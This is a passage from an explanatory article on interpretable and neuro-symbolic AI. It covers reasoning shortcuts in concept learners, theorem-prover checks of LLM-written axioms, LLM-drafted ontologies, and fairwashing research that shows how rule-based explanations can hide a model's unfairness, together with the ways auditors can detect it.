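
- β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every combination g in the data.

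If the rule is fixed as β\*, a reasoning shortcut is any α that meets this condition without reading every concept correctly. If the network also learns the rule, a joint reasoning shortcut is a pair (α, β) that meets the condition but can't be turned into the correct reading and the true rule by reordering the concepts and renaming their values. Reading both switches upside down is therefore a shortcut under a fixed rule, which already gives "up" a meaning, but not under a learned one.

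Marconato and colleagues analysed the fixed-rule case in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). They derived a formula for the number of shortcuts, which depends on the rule and on which combinations occur in the data, and studied which additions to training reduce that number. They also found that shortcuts may be impossible to eliminate if the concepts don't fully determine the answer. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), Marconato and Teso formally link shortcuts to the optima of the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. A shortcut can have as low a loss as the intended solution, so training for longer doesn't remove it.

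*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to learned rules. Its formula counts every pair (α, β) that fits and subtracts the pairs that are correct up to order and names. In the switch example, there are four combinations. If a rule labels n of the four as "on", the network can map the two combinations that turn the lamp on in n² ways and the other two in (4 − n)² ways, so n²(4 − n)² pairs fit with that rule. Over all 16 rules, the total is 36 + 96 + 36 = 168 pairs, from the rules with n = 1, 2 and 3. Eight of these are correct, since one can swap the two concepts and invert either of them, which leaves 160 joint shortcuts. With the rule fixed as XOR, there are only 15 shortcuts.

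All this assumes that the network processes both switches together. If it must read each switch from a separate photograph, only the four readings in the table above fit, and none is a joint shortcut.

### When the solution is unique

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a network must learn the right concepts and the right rule, up to order and names, if it fits the data as well as possible and four conditions hold:

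- The input determines the true concepts.
- The concepts determine the answer, without noise.
- The network cannot gain by hedging. If two combinations of concepts lead to different answers, dividing its belief between them must give a less confident answer than it could get by committing to one.
- No joint shortcut exists among networks that read each combination in one definite way.

Adding two handwritten digits meets the last condition if the network reads each digit separately and in the same way. If it confused two digits, such as 3 and 5, it could not distinguish 3 + 3 from 5 + 3, although the answers are 6 and 8. It must therefore distinguish all ten digits, and the learned rule can undo any swap in their labels.

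Predicting only whether the sum is odd or even doesn't meet it. The network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 without changing any answer. Bortolotti and colleagues counted the shortcuts for smaller versions of this task:

| Number of different digits | Shortcuts, rule fixed | Joint shortcuts, rule learned | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused parts of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
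| 4 | 63 | about 111,000 | about 127 |
| 6 | about 3,000 | about 4 × 10¹¹ | about 17,000 |
| 8 | about 262,000 | about 5 × 10²⁰ | about 4.2 million |

The paper describes the digits in the smallest case as running from 0 to 4, but the counts match the four digits 0 to 3. With four digits, 16 readings fit because they keep every odd digit odd and every even digit even, and another 16 fit because they switch odd and even for every digit. Allowing the two positions to swap doubles the total to 64, one of which is correct.

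The numbers in the third column are huge mostly because they count the same shortcuts repeatedly. A network that reads every digit as 0 or 1 never uses the entry for 2 + 3 in its truth table, so that entry can hold any value, and each value counts as another shortcut. With the duplicates removed, learning the rule still doubles the number of shortcuts for four digits and multiplies it by about 16 for eight. The unused entries never affect an answer, but they could mislead someone who reads the table as a theory of arithmetic.

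The theorem is hard to apply when nobody has a theory, because counting the shortcuts requires the true rule and a list of the true concepts. The count also depends on which concepts are intended. If they were "odd" and "even", reading each digit as 0 or 1 would be right. Bortolotti and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Goyal and colleagues that a related kind of network can recover the intended concepts from answers if training favours sparse solutions. A preference for few concepts can therefore help under some assumptions, although it favours the wrong solution in the lamp example.

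### What networks learned in practice

To find out whether networks actually learn such solutions, Bortolotti and colleagues trained several kinds on tasks with known concepts and rules. DeepProbLog received the true rule and had to learn only the concepts. A concept bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning had to learn both. None received concept labels in these tests. The researchers matched the learned concepts to the true ones as well as possible, then scored them. To score a learned rule, they gave it the true concept values and checked its answers. The scores are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

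| Task | Method | Answers | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Is the sum odd or even? | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | given |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Scenes of simple objects | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | given |
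| | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

On addition, where no shortcut exists, the networks recovered the digits and the rule from the sums alone. On the odd-or-even task, their answers were still mostly right, but when the learned rules were given the true digits, they did about as well as guessing. Deep Symbolic Learning had a "collapse" score of 0.80, meaning it used only two of the ten digit values, which is consistent with reading only whether each digit was odd or even. DeepProbLog did better but still misread most digits, so supplying a correct theory doesn't ensure that its concepts keep their meaning.

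The scenes contain two to four objects of various shapes, colours, materials and sizes, and a logical formula defines each of three classes. For example, every scene in one class must contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The concept bottleneck model classified nearly every scene correctly, but its rule was almost useless when applied to the true concepts.

Another experiment tested what happens on new kinds of input. The training pairs for the odd-or-even task included every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. On such pairs, a network can succeed by subtracting the second digit's 0 or 1 from the first's, but for an even digit followed by an odd one this gives −1, which is not a valid answer. Bortolotti and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models with different kinds of help and tested them on the missing pairs:

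| Help during training | Answers on familiar pairs | Answers on the missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without help, the models failed on almost every pair missing from training, though their performance on familiar pairs showed no sign of a problem. Concept labels taught them to read the digits, but no training pair showed what to do with an even digit followed by an odd one. Examples of the rule covered those combinations, but didn't help a model that couldn't read the digits.

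### Stopping for a pedestrian

A self-driving car has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If it learns only from the correct actions, it can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop every time. When a child crosses the road, it would justify stopping by citing a red light. If someone installed the same system in an ambulance and added a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive at the child, even though the new rule is correct and the system applies it properly.

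Bortolotti and colleagues tested two methods on BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes that people labelled with 21 concepts and four actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right). DeepProbLog, which was given the traffic rules, scored 0.69 on the actions and 0.44 on the concepts. The concept bottleneck model, which had to learn the rules, scored 0.62 on the actions, 0.43 on the concepts and 0.42 on the rules. Having the traffic rules therefore made almost no difference to how well a network learned the concepts.

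These figures are weaker evidence of shortcuts than the results on digits because neither method predicted the actions well, as Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge. A shortcut fits the training data perfectly by definition, while these networks may have failed to learn the task. The researchers could not test Deep Symbolic Learning here because 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2²¹ combinations, about two million, and the tables would not fit in memory.

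### What the remedies can rule out

Labels for every concept on every kind of input force the network to recognize the concepts correctly. In the digit experiments, they improved both the concepts and the rule. However, they don't guarantee the right rule when two concepts usually occur together, because the rule can use either one. They are also expensive to collect. BDD-OIA required about 330,000 concept labels for its nearly 16,000 training scenes. Large pretrained models can supply labels much more cheaply, but Bortolotti and colleagues warn that mistaken labels could pass on those models' biases and create new shortcuts.

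Another option is to train the network on several tasks that share concepts. Suppose the staircase has a second lamp, which is on only when both switches are up. If both rules are fixed, reading the switches upside down no longer works, and the number of shortcuts falls from 15 to three. But if the network learns both rules, it can still read the switches upside down by learning that the second lamp is on when both switches are down. Extra tasks can prevent the network from merging concepts, but they can't determine the concepts' names. Finding enough different tasks that depend on the same concepts can also be difficult.

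Reconstruction requires the network to rebuild its input from the concepts, plus some extra variables for details such as handwriting. If it read every odd digit as 1, it would lack the information to redraw a 3 rather than a 7. Under ideal conditions, reconstruction therefore prevents the network from reading two different combinations as the same one. For the two switches, this leaves 4! = 24 readings. Eight are correct except that they may swap the two switches, or exchange "up" and "down" for either or both. The other 16 scramble the concepts. In one of these, "left switch up" means "exactly one switch is up", while "right switch up" keeps its meaning. Reconstruction needs no concept labels, but it becomes impractical for large inputs. In the odd-or-even experiments, it didn't improve the concepts or the rule.

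Bortolotti and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar readings to altered copies of the same picture and different readings to different pictures. This kept the network from merging digits but did not make the learned rules correct. Processing each object separately takes fewer resources and is often more effective, and it eliminates all 160 joint shortcuts for the switches. However, all their digit experiments already did this, so it was not enough for the odd-or-even task. It also requires separating the objects, which is harder when a concept describes a whole street scene.

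If shortcuts remain, a system can at least warn users about them. BEARS, a method that Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains several networks that read the concepts in different ways but all fit the answers. With the rule fixed as XOR, some might read the switches correctly and others upside down. The average probability they give to the left switch being up would then be near 50%, a sign that the user shouldn't rely on that concept, even though all the networks give the same answer for the lamp.

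Bortolotti and colleagues adapted BEARS to learned rules. One network learns the concepts and the rule, and the others keep that rule but learn different readings of the concepts. On the odd-or-even task, this raised the concept score from 0.07 to 0.30 but lowered the rule score from 0.50 to 0.36. On addition, which had no shortcuts, it lowered the answer score from 0.91 to 0.76. Training several networks also takes more computation. Because the networks all share one rule, their disagreement can show that a concept is uncertain under that rule, but not that the rule is false.

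## Having a language model write axioms and a prover check them

A language model can write an axiom such as "a violin is an instrument" without labelled pictures or a data table, as easily as GPT-4 supplied names for neurons. Checking that such axioms are true and that the conclusion follows from them is harder. Since 2024, researchers have checked whether the conclusion follows by using a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if each step towards it obeys fixed rules of logic.

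Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, introduced one such system, Explanation-Refiner. They tested it on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis). Each problem came with an explanation written by people. For example, the premise says that a woman is playing the violin, the hypothesis says that she is playing an instrument, and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument. If p is the premise, E the explanation and h the hypothesis, the explanation is valid when

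- p ∪ E ⊨ h.

### From sentences to a proof

Explanation-Refiner works in a loop:

1. The language model translates the explanation into axioms, and the premise and hypothesis into a theorem.
2. The prover, Isabelle/HOL, looks for syntax errors in the translation. The model corrects them, in up to three attempts.
3. The model outlines an argument in words, notes which sentences it doesn't need, and writes the argument as formal proof steps.
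4. Isabelle runs the proof. If every step succeeds, the explanation is valid and the loop ends.
5. If a step fails, the program drops the unused sentences and gives the model the failed step, the error message and the axioms involved. The model revises the explanation, and the loop returns to step 1, up to ten times.

The translation treats each action as an object. "A woman plays a violin" becomes Woman(x), Violin(y), Playing(e), Agent(e, x) and Patient(e, y), where e is an act of playing, x does it, and y is what x plays. Isabelle treats these names as symbols without meaning, so Woman and Lady are unrelated until an axiom connects them.

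Automatic checking depends on translating the axioms into formal logic. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) includes tests of OpenAI's o4-mini on axioms in ordinary English, and notes that a program can't verify the logic of the model's steps in that case.

### A lady with a book

In one published example, the premise describes a woman in glasses who is perusing a photo album in a wicker chair. The hypothesis is that there is a lady with a book. The explanation went through three versions:

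| Version | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. | Invalid |
| 2 | A woman can be called a lady. A photo album is a type of book. | Invalid |
| 3 | The same two sentences, and: if a woman is perusing a photo album, she is with a book. | Valid |

The first version describes one lady and has no general rule that makes the woman in the premise a lady. The second has that rule and another that makes the album a book, but nothing about being "with" anything. The third adds that the woman is with the album because she is perusing it. She is a lady by the first sentence, and the album is a book by the second.

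The last sentence means something slightly different in logic:

- for all x, y and e: Woman(x) ∧ PhotoAlbum(y) ∧ Perusing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y) → With(x, y)

This axiom puts the woman with the album but doesn't mention a book, so the proof needs the second sentence to establish that the album is a book. The English version already puts her with a book, so a reader would think the second sentence unnecessary. The translation of the premise also contains Woman(x), Glasses(x) and BlackFramed(x), which makes the woman a pair of glasses. Isabelle accepted this because no axiom rules it out, and the proof never uses it.

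In another example, the premise is that a bartender is dressed in black, and the hypothesis is that there is a person in black. The second version of the explanation said that bartenders are people and that a person wearing black is in black. The proof failed because the translated premise used the symbol Dress and the axiom used Wearing. It succeeded after the model replaced "wearing" with "dressed in". A proof can therefore fail because of mismatched words even when no knowledge is missing.

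### Validity before and after refinement

The 2024 tests used 100 problems from each of three datasets. Explanations in e-SNLI, which covers everyday scenes, have one sentence. Those in QASC, a set of science questions, typically have two, and those in WorldTree, another science set, have up to 16.

A year later, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, presented a successor, Faithful-Refiner. It parses the grammar of each sentence before translating it, checks the translation for more kinds of error, and works out simple implications between the sentences to guide the proof. The table shows the percentage of valid explanations before and after refinement. The first row comes from 2024 and the rest from 2025:

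| Model | System | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Explanation-Refiner | 36 → 84 | 12 → 55 | 2 → 37 |
| GPT-4o | Explanation-Refiner | 31 → 71 | 4 → 26 | 2 → 13 |
| | Faithful-Refiner | 39 → 89 | 10 → 79 | 9 → 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Explanation-Refiner | 13 → 30 | 3 → 20 | 0 → 4 |
| | Faithful-Refiner | 32 → 77 | 12 → 71 | 5 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Explanation-Refiner | 23 → 51 | 4 → 18 | 2 → 15 |
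| | Faithful-Refiner | 36 → 78 | 11 → 68 | 6 → 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Explanation-Refiner | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
| | Faithful-Refiner | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 |

The older system did much worse with GPT-4o than it had with GPT-4 a year earlier, apparently on the same problems. On e-SNLI, the new system with GPT-4o scores 18 points higher than the older system did in the 2025 rerun, but only five points higher than the older system's original result.

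The "before" figures depend on the quality of the translation as well as the explanations. Every model started from the same human-written sentences, but the share of e-SNLI explanations counted as valid ranged from 13% to 41%, depending on the model and system. Translation also mattered in the 2024 experiments, where Llama2-70b successfully refined only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations when it did everything itself, but 65% when GPT-4 did the translating. On WorldTree, the weaker 2024 models refined few explanations (3% for Llama2-70b and 5% each for Mixtral-8x7b and Mistral-small), compared with 29% for GPT-3.5.

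Precise feedback from the prover matters most for long explanations. When Faithful-Refiner's feedback to GPT-4o showed only that a proof had failed, not where, the share of WorldTree explanations that were valid fell from 56% to 17%.

### Translation errors that help a proof

A WorldTree problem asks for an explanation of why a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. One of the sentences in the refined explanation is that natural disasters can cause animals to leave an environment. Its translation is:

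- for all x, y and z: NaturalDisaster(x) ∧ Animal(y) ∧ Environment(z) → there is an e with Leave(e) ∧ Agent(e, y) ∧ Patient(e, z)

According to this axiom, if a natural disaster happens anywhere, every animal leaves every environment. For example, a flood in Peru would imply that a penguin in Antarctica leaves the Sahara. The proof needs only five more axioms: a forest fire is a wildfire, a wildfire is a natural disaster, a deer is an animal, a woodland is a forest, and a forest is an environment. The proof doesn't use the sentence that deer live in forests, so no step places the deer near the fire.

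The proof depended on the mistranslation. The original sentences say only that disasters *can* drive animals away, and it doesn't follow that this fire would.

To catch such errors, Faithful-Refiner has a language model compare words like "all" and "some" in the translation with its knowledge of the world. Quan and colleagues tested this check by switching it off and counting errors by hand in 100 theories per model. They report that DeepSeek-V3's rate of such errors on QASC rose by ten percentage points, to 35%, yet the share of explanations that counted as valid also rose, from 90% to 93%. "All" is a stronger claim than "some", so using it wrongly can make a proof easier and raise the validity score.

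They also measured faithfulness by turning the logic back into English with fixed rules and comparing the result with the original sentence. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the new system averaged 0.79 on e-SNLI and 0.60 on WorldTree, compared with 0.67 and 0.42 for the old one. But the score can stay high even when a translation loses important information. For "the boy is inside of the building", a full translation scored 0.93, and one that left out the building still scored 0.81.

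Another approach is to translate the same text several times. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this for medical device requirements, which usually have no correct formal version to compare the translations with. If independent translations disagree, the original wording may be ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence because a model can make the same mistake every time. The system also asks a solver for concrete counterexamples, which proved the most useful feedback for repairs. Similarly, *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) describes a game-playing system in which a language model writes rules from other players' statements and a majority vote settles whether Isabelle has verified the result. Voting makes the verdict more stable but doesn't test the rules themselves.

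### Valid, true and faithful

A completed proof shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms as translated, but not that the axioms are true. In 2024, Quan and colleagues therefore had people check the refined explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for false sentences. The judges found none in e-SNLI or WorldTree, but in QASC 2.27% of GPT-3.5's explanations and 1.82% of GPT-4's contained errors. A typical error was the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes.

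These low rates are encouraging but limited in what they show. The explanations started from human-written sentences, and the judges assessed the sentences rather than their translations, so a true sentence with a false translation could pass.

Models do worse when they write axioms from scratch. Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025), in *Commonsense on Demand*, asked two models for a commonsense axiom for each of 4,000 sentence pairs, half from SNLI and half from a harder dataset, ANLI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated the axioms, and these shares counted as correct:

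| Model | SNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44% | 38% |

The judge rated how helpful each axiom was, and an axiom needed nine out of ten to count as correct, so some of the "incorrect" axioms may be true but irrelevant. Bad axioms still lowered accuracy. When Llama received all its own axioms, its accuracy on SNLI fell from 69.5% to 65.9%. On pairs where neither "yes" nor "no" follows, it fell from 57% to 32%, because the axioms led the model to draw unsupported conclusions. With only the highly rated axioms, Llama's overall accuracy rose to 73.4%, and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 76.8% to 85.3%. But the judge had seen the correct answer when it rated the axioms, so the same filter can't be used on a new case, where the answer is unknown.

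A valid proof also doesn't describe how a model reached its answer. In the tests of Explanation-Refiner, the dataset supplied the conclusion, and the language model only had to find support for it. GPT-4 could likewise write axioms that support an image classifier's output without knowing anything about the classifier. One would still have to measure how well the axioms predict the classifier's output on other inputs, as with rules learned by systematic questioning.

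### A rule that restates the conclusion

Suppose a lending program refuses a loan to Ana, who rents her flat. Asked for the missing axiom, a language model writes "anyone who rents is refused a loan":

- Rents ⊑ Refused

The axiom "anyone who rents is refused a loan" and the fact Rents(ana) together entail Refused(ana). The explanation is valid, but it only repeats Ana's case with "anyone" in place of her name. If the program had approved her loan, the model could have written "anyone who rents gets a loan", and that proof would have succeeded too.

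The bartender example comes close to this, because its last axiom is that a person dressed in black is in black. The 2024 judges also looked for explanations that only repeated the premise and hypothesis. They found none in e-SNLI, the source of that example, and relatively few elsewhere, mostly in WorldTree.

Most automatic checks would miss the rule about renters:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Prove the conclusion | The rule passes. |
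| Try to prove "false" from the axioms and facts, which succeeds only if they contradict each other | The rule passes, unless the facts include a renter with a loan. |
| Drop axioms that the proof doesn't need | The rule stays, because the proof needs it. |
| See whether one axiom leads straight from the facts to the conclusion | This catches the rule, but also rejects "a violin is an instrument". |
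| Ask for an explanation of the opposite answer | This also succeeds, a warning that the proof is weak evidence. |
| Apply the rule to other applicants | This catches the rule if the program has approved other renters. |
| Ask a lending expert or look for a written policy | This can reveal that nothing supports the rule. |

The best way to test whether the rule describes the program is to check it against other applicants. If 80 of them rent and the program approved 50 of those, the rule is wrong for most renters. If the program refused all 80, the rule is a real finding about the program, even though it looked circular in Ana's case.

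The model could avoid this test by adding conditions, for example "anyone who rents, is 34 and works as a nurse in Leeds is refused a loan". If Ana is the only such applicant, no other case can contradict the rule. Each axiom should therefore be reported with the number of other cases that meet its conditions, as with rules mined from a table.

### Checking against labels and records

*Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method against known answers. A language model translates a clinical trial's criteria and a patient's record into constraints, and the solver Z3 checks them for a contradiction. The patient counts as eligible if there is none, so missing information favours eligibility.

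In their example, a trial accepts only patients with an ECOG score of at least 3, meaning they spend more than half their waking hours in a bed or chair. The record gives no score but describes a man who walks independently and does his own shopping. Without a score, Z3 finds no contradiction. The language model can infer a score of 0 or 1, which makes him ineligible. The inferred score is a claim about one patient rather than a general axiom, but it can be wrong in the same way.

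The researchers used 600 patient–trial pairs, half of them eligible. Here is the average accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, OLMo 3 32B and Qwen3-VL 32B:

| Dataset year | Model alone | With solver | With solver and inferred facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64.5% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 2022 | 65.0% | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| 2023 | 58.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |

Most of the gain came from the solver. The inferred facts lowered accuracy slightly in one year and raised it slightly in the other two. They helped more when the researchers removed or weakened clues in records that had been classified correctly both with and without them. Accuracy on those records then fell to 98.0% with inferred facts and 91.5% without them. Qu and colleagues still recommend human review, because the model can infer too much. The labels also cover only the final decision, which can be right even when an inferred fact is wrong.

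Other systems tie axioms to sources. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a proof can use an observation only if the program has already logged evidence for it. This stops a language model from inventing the observation, but the proof's conclusion can still be wrong if the axioms it assumes are false. *PEIRCE* (2025) presents a general framework in which a model draws on knowledge resources to propose explanations and separate critics look for faults. A source gives a reviewer something to check, although the source can be wrong or the model can misread it.

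### Drafting whole ontologies

Language models can also draft a complete ontology. The usual starting point is a list of competency questions, such as "which trains carry freight?", that the finished ontology must be able to answer. *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 such questions from ten ontologies, with 29 user stories describing what the ontologies were for.

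They compared two prompting methods. In Memoryless CQbyCQ, the model writes a separate small ontology for each question, and a program merges them. In Ontogenia, the model works through the question in stages, reuses standard design patterns, and reviews its draft.

A question counts as "modelled" if the draft has all the classes and properties needed to write a database query for it. If exactly one property is missing, the draft has a "minor issue". A class or property is "superfluous" if no query uses it. Experts also reviewed the drafts.

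Lippolis and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B on material from a university course. With Ontogenia, o1-preview met the requirements well enough to be useful to ontology engineers and significantly outperformed novices, who were master's students. The researchers also found common mistakes and uneven quality.

"Modelled" is a weak standard for an explanation because it applies however poor the modelling is. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Ontology Generation* (2025) uses the same definition. A draft with the classes LongTrain and FreightTrain could pass every question about which trains are long or carry freight, even if it contained the false axiom that every long train is a freight train. Only three of the 100 questions were about restrictions, such as a rule that every passenger train has a passenger car.

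*CQ4OE*, a benchmark from September 2026, tests axioms more directly by linking each question to the classes, properties and axioms needed to answer it. The nine language models tested were better at recovering terms named in the questions than at arranging them in a hierarchy, modelling properties or writing axioms. A draft might therefore include the term "long freight train" but not define it, the same gap that left picture i1 without a justification.

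## Choosing between rule sets that describe the same model equally well

Checking a theory against other applicants exposes many bad explanations. But several theories can match the model almost equally well on those applicants and still give very different reasons for its decisions, so someone who prefers one of those reasons can search for a theory that produces it.

### Searching for a fair-looking explanation

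Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company whose model treats two groups unequally. Some customers complain, and the company has to explain its decisions about them. It looks for a theory that mostly matches those decisions but appears fairer than the model, a practice they call fairwashing. Their program, LaundryML, does this with rule lists, another name for decision lists:

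1. Collect the model's answers for everyone who complained and treat them as labels.
2. Find the rule list that minimises (1 − β) × (share of answers that differ from the model's) + β × unfairness + λ × (number of rules).
3. Forbid one of that list's conditions and search again, until there are 50 lists.
4. Pick the most convenient one.

Unfairness here is the difference between the two groups' shares of positive answers, and β sets how much it counts. Aïvodji and colleagues tried 12 settings on each of two datasets, which gave up to 600 lists per dataset. One was the *adult* census data, where they compared men and women. The other was ProPublica's records of offenders in Florida, where they compared people by race. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they chose the one with the highest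 fidelity:

| Dataset | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the list | Fidelity of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence, ranked gender second in the model and last in the rule list on the *adult* data. On the ProPublica data, race fell from fifth place in the model to 13th in the rule list. However, the ProPublica list imitates the model poorly, and their predictions differ for about one person in four.

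Explaining a single decision is easier. The *adult* experiments included 2,634 women whom the model had rejected and whose neighbourhoods (the people most similar to each woman) showed unequal treatment. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that also rejected her and had zero unfairness in her neighbourhood. A list that rejects everybody would do the same, so agreement with one decision barely tests whether a list describes the model.

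In 2019 the fidelity of such a theory tended to fall slightly on people it was not built for, which could help expose it. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that the drop is usually too small to be convincing evidence. The study used four datasets and several kinds of model, and explained the models with logistic regressions (weighted sums of features) that were less than half as unfair. Fidelity stayed above 92% on *adult*, 96% on bank marketing data, 90% on credit card data and 81% on the Florida records. The credit card result is weaker evidence because those models were hardly unfair to begin with. An explanation built for one model often fitted others too. One with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other models.

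Fidelity can stay this high because the theory and the model disagree about few applicants. Suppose that one applicant in ten is a woman, and that a model accepts 20% of women and 40% of men. A theory that accepts 30% of women but otherwise agrees with the model halves the gap in acceptance rates. It contradicts the model about only one applicant in a hundred, so its fidelity is 99%.

### Law students and a bail model

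A theory can also mislead people by leaving out the features they object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

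Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the wanted features. They wrote three rule sets to explain it, and 41 of the students each saw either one of these or the model itself. The question was whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
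|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rule set 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rule set 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rule set 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is too large for one or two students to explain. The students' written reasons were also mostly about race and gender. A warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes didn't prevent the effect.

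Rule set 2 has the highest fidelity of the three, so an analyst who maximised fidelity alone would have chosen an explanation that mentions race. But its lead over rule set 3 is only 0.7 percentage points, or about 56 of some 8,000 test defendants. The model was also a short rule set, which probably made it easier to imitate than a neural network.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still be misleading, because two features can coincide in every case, as the two rows of traffic signals did. More generally, a theory can leave out race and keep high fidelity if other features predict race well enough.

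### Renting and birthplace

The rule that Ana's lender refuses anyone who rents could therefore fit hundreds of other applicants and still be wrong about the program. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, and that nearly all the renters were born abroad:

| Rents | Born abroad | Applicants | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 396 |
| No | No | 580 | 6 |
| Yes | No | 12 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 8 | 7 |

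Four simple rules describe the program almost equally well. They differ only about the 20 people in the last two rows:

| Rule: refuse anyone who | Fidelity on all 1,000 | Correct answers on the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| rents | 97.4% | 4 |
| was born abroad | 98.6% | 16 |
| rents and was born abroad | 98.0% | 10 |
| rents or was born abroad | 98.0% | 10 |

An auditor can't tell these rules apart using applicants from the first two rows, however many are collected. That takes renters born in the country or homeowners born abroad. Together they make up only 2% of applicants, so a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 36% of the time.

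The rule about renting hides the program's reason for refusing people, but it refuses 98% of the people born abroad and 2% of the others, almost the same rates as the program. An auditor who calculated these rates would see the problem even though the rule never mentions birthplace. This check doesn't help against LaundryML, which selects rule lists because their rates look similar across groups.

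### Misleading theories without bad intent

An honest learner can also choose the rule about renting. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) scores a decision tree by counting its errors and adding a penalty γ for each leaf, which is an endpoint where the tree gives an answer. Suppose γ is 10, and the applicants born abroad come equally from three countries, each with its own column in the table. The tree about renting makes 26 errors and has two leaves, so it scores 26 + 20 = 46. The tree about birthplace makes 14 errors, but it needs a separate split for each country and therefore has four leaves, so it scores 14 + 40 = 54. The learner chooses the tree with the lower score and reports that the program refuses renters.

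Readers may also find a rule about renting more plausible because lenders often ask about housing. The problem also arises outside fairness. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate approximations of the same simulation can give conflicting physical explanations.

Ordinary errors can make a theory look fairer than the model as well. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, derive how much. Suppose the theory accepts a share T of the people the model accepts and a share F of the people it rejects, and that T and F are the same for both groups. Then

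- gap in the theory = gap in the model × (T − F).

If T is 0.95 and F is 0.10, a 20-point gap in the model becomes a 17-point gap in the theory, even without any manipulation. If the error rates differ between the two groups, the theory can understate the gap further or exaggerate it.

### Testing where the theories disagree

The most direct remedy is to find inputs on which the rival theories disagree and compare their answers with the model's. The two rules disagree on 20 of the lender's applicants, and the rule about birthplace matches the model for 16 of them, while the rule about renting matches it for four. The rules' fidelity therefore differs by 60 percentage points on these applicants, compared with 1.2 points overall.

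Researchers already use this idea to choose which examples people should label. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) and *REALITrees* (2026) take sets of decision trees that fit the training data about equally well and use disagreement among the trees to find where a new label would be most useful. An auditor with access to a model can easily get such labels by querying it.

This test can only reject theories that somebody has proposed. If the program actually responds to a foreign-sounding surname, the birthplace rule might still win on all 20 applicants, because surname and birthplace coincide for them too.

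### Changing one feature at a time

If the informative applicants don't exist, the auditor can create them by editing an application. Take someone who rents, was born abroad and was refused. The four rules predict different results when the auditor changes one entry and leaves the rest alone:

| Rule: refuse anyone who | Changed to homeowner | Changed to born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| rents | Accept | Refuse |
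| was born abroad | Refuse | Accept |
| rents and was born abroad | Accept | Accept |
| rents or was born abroad | Refuse | Refuse |

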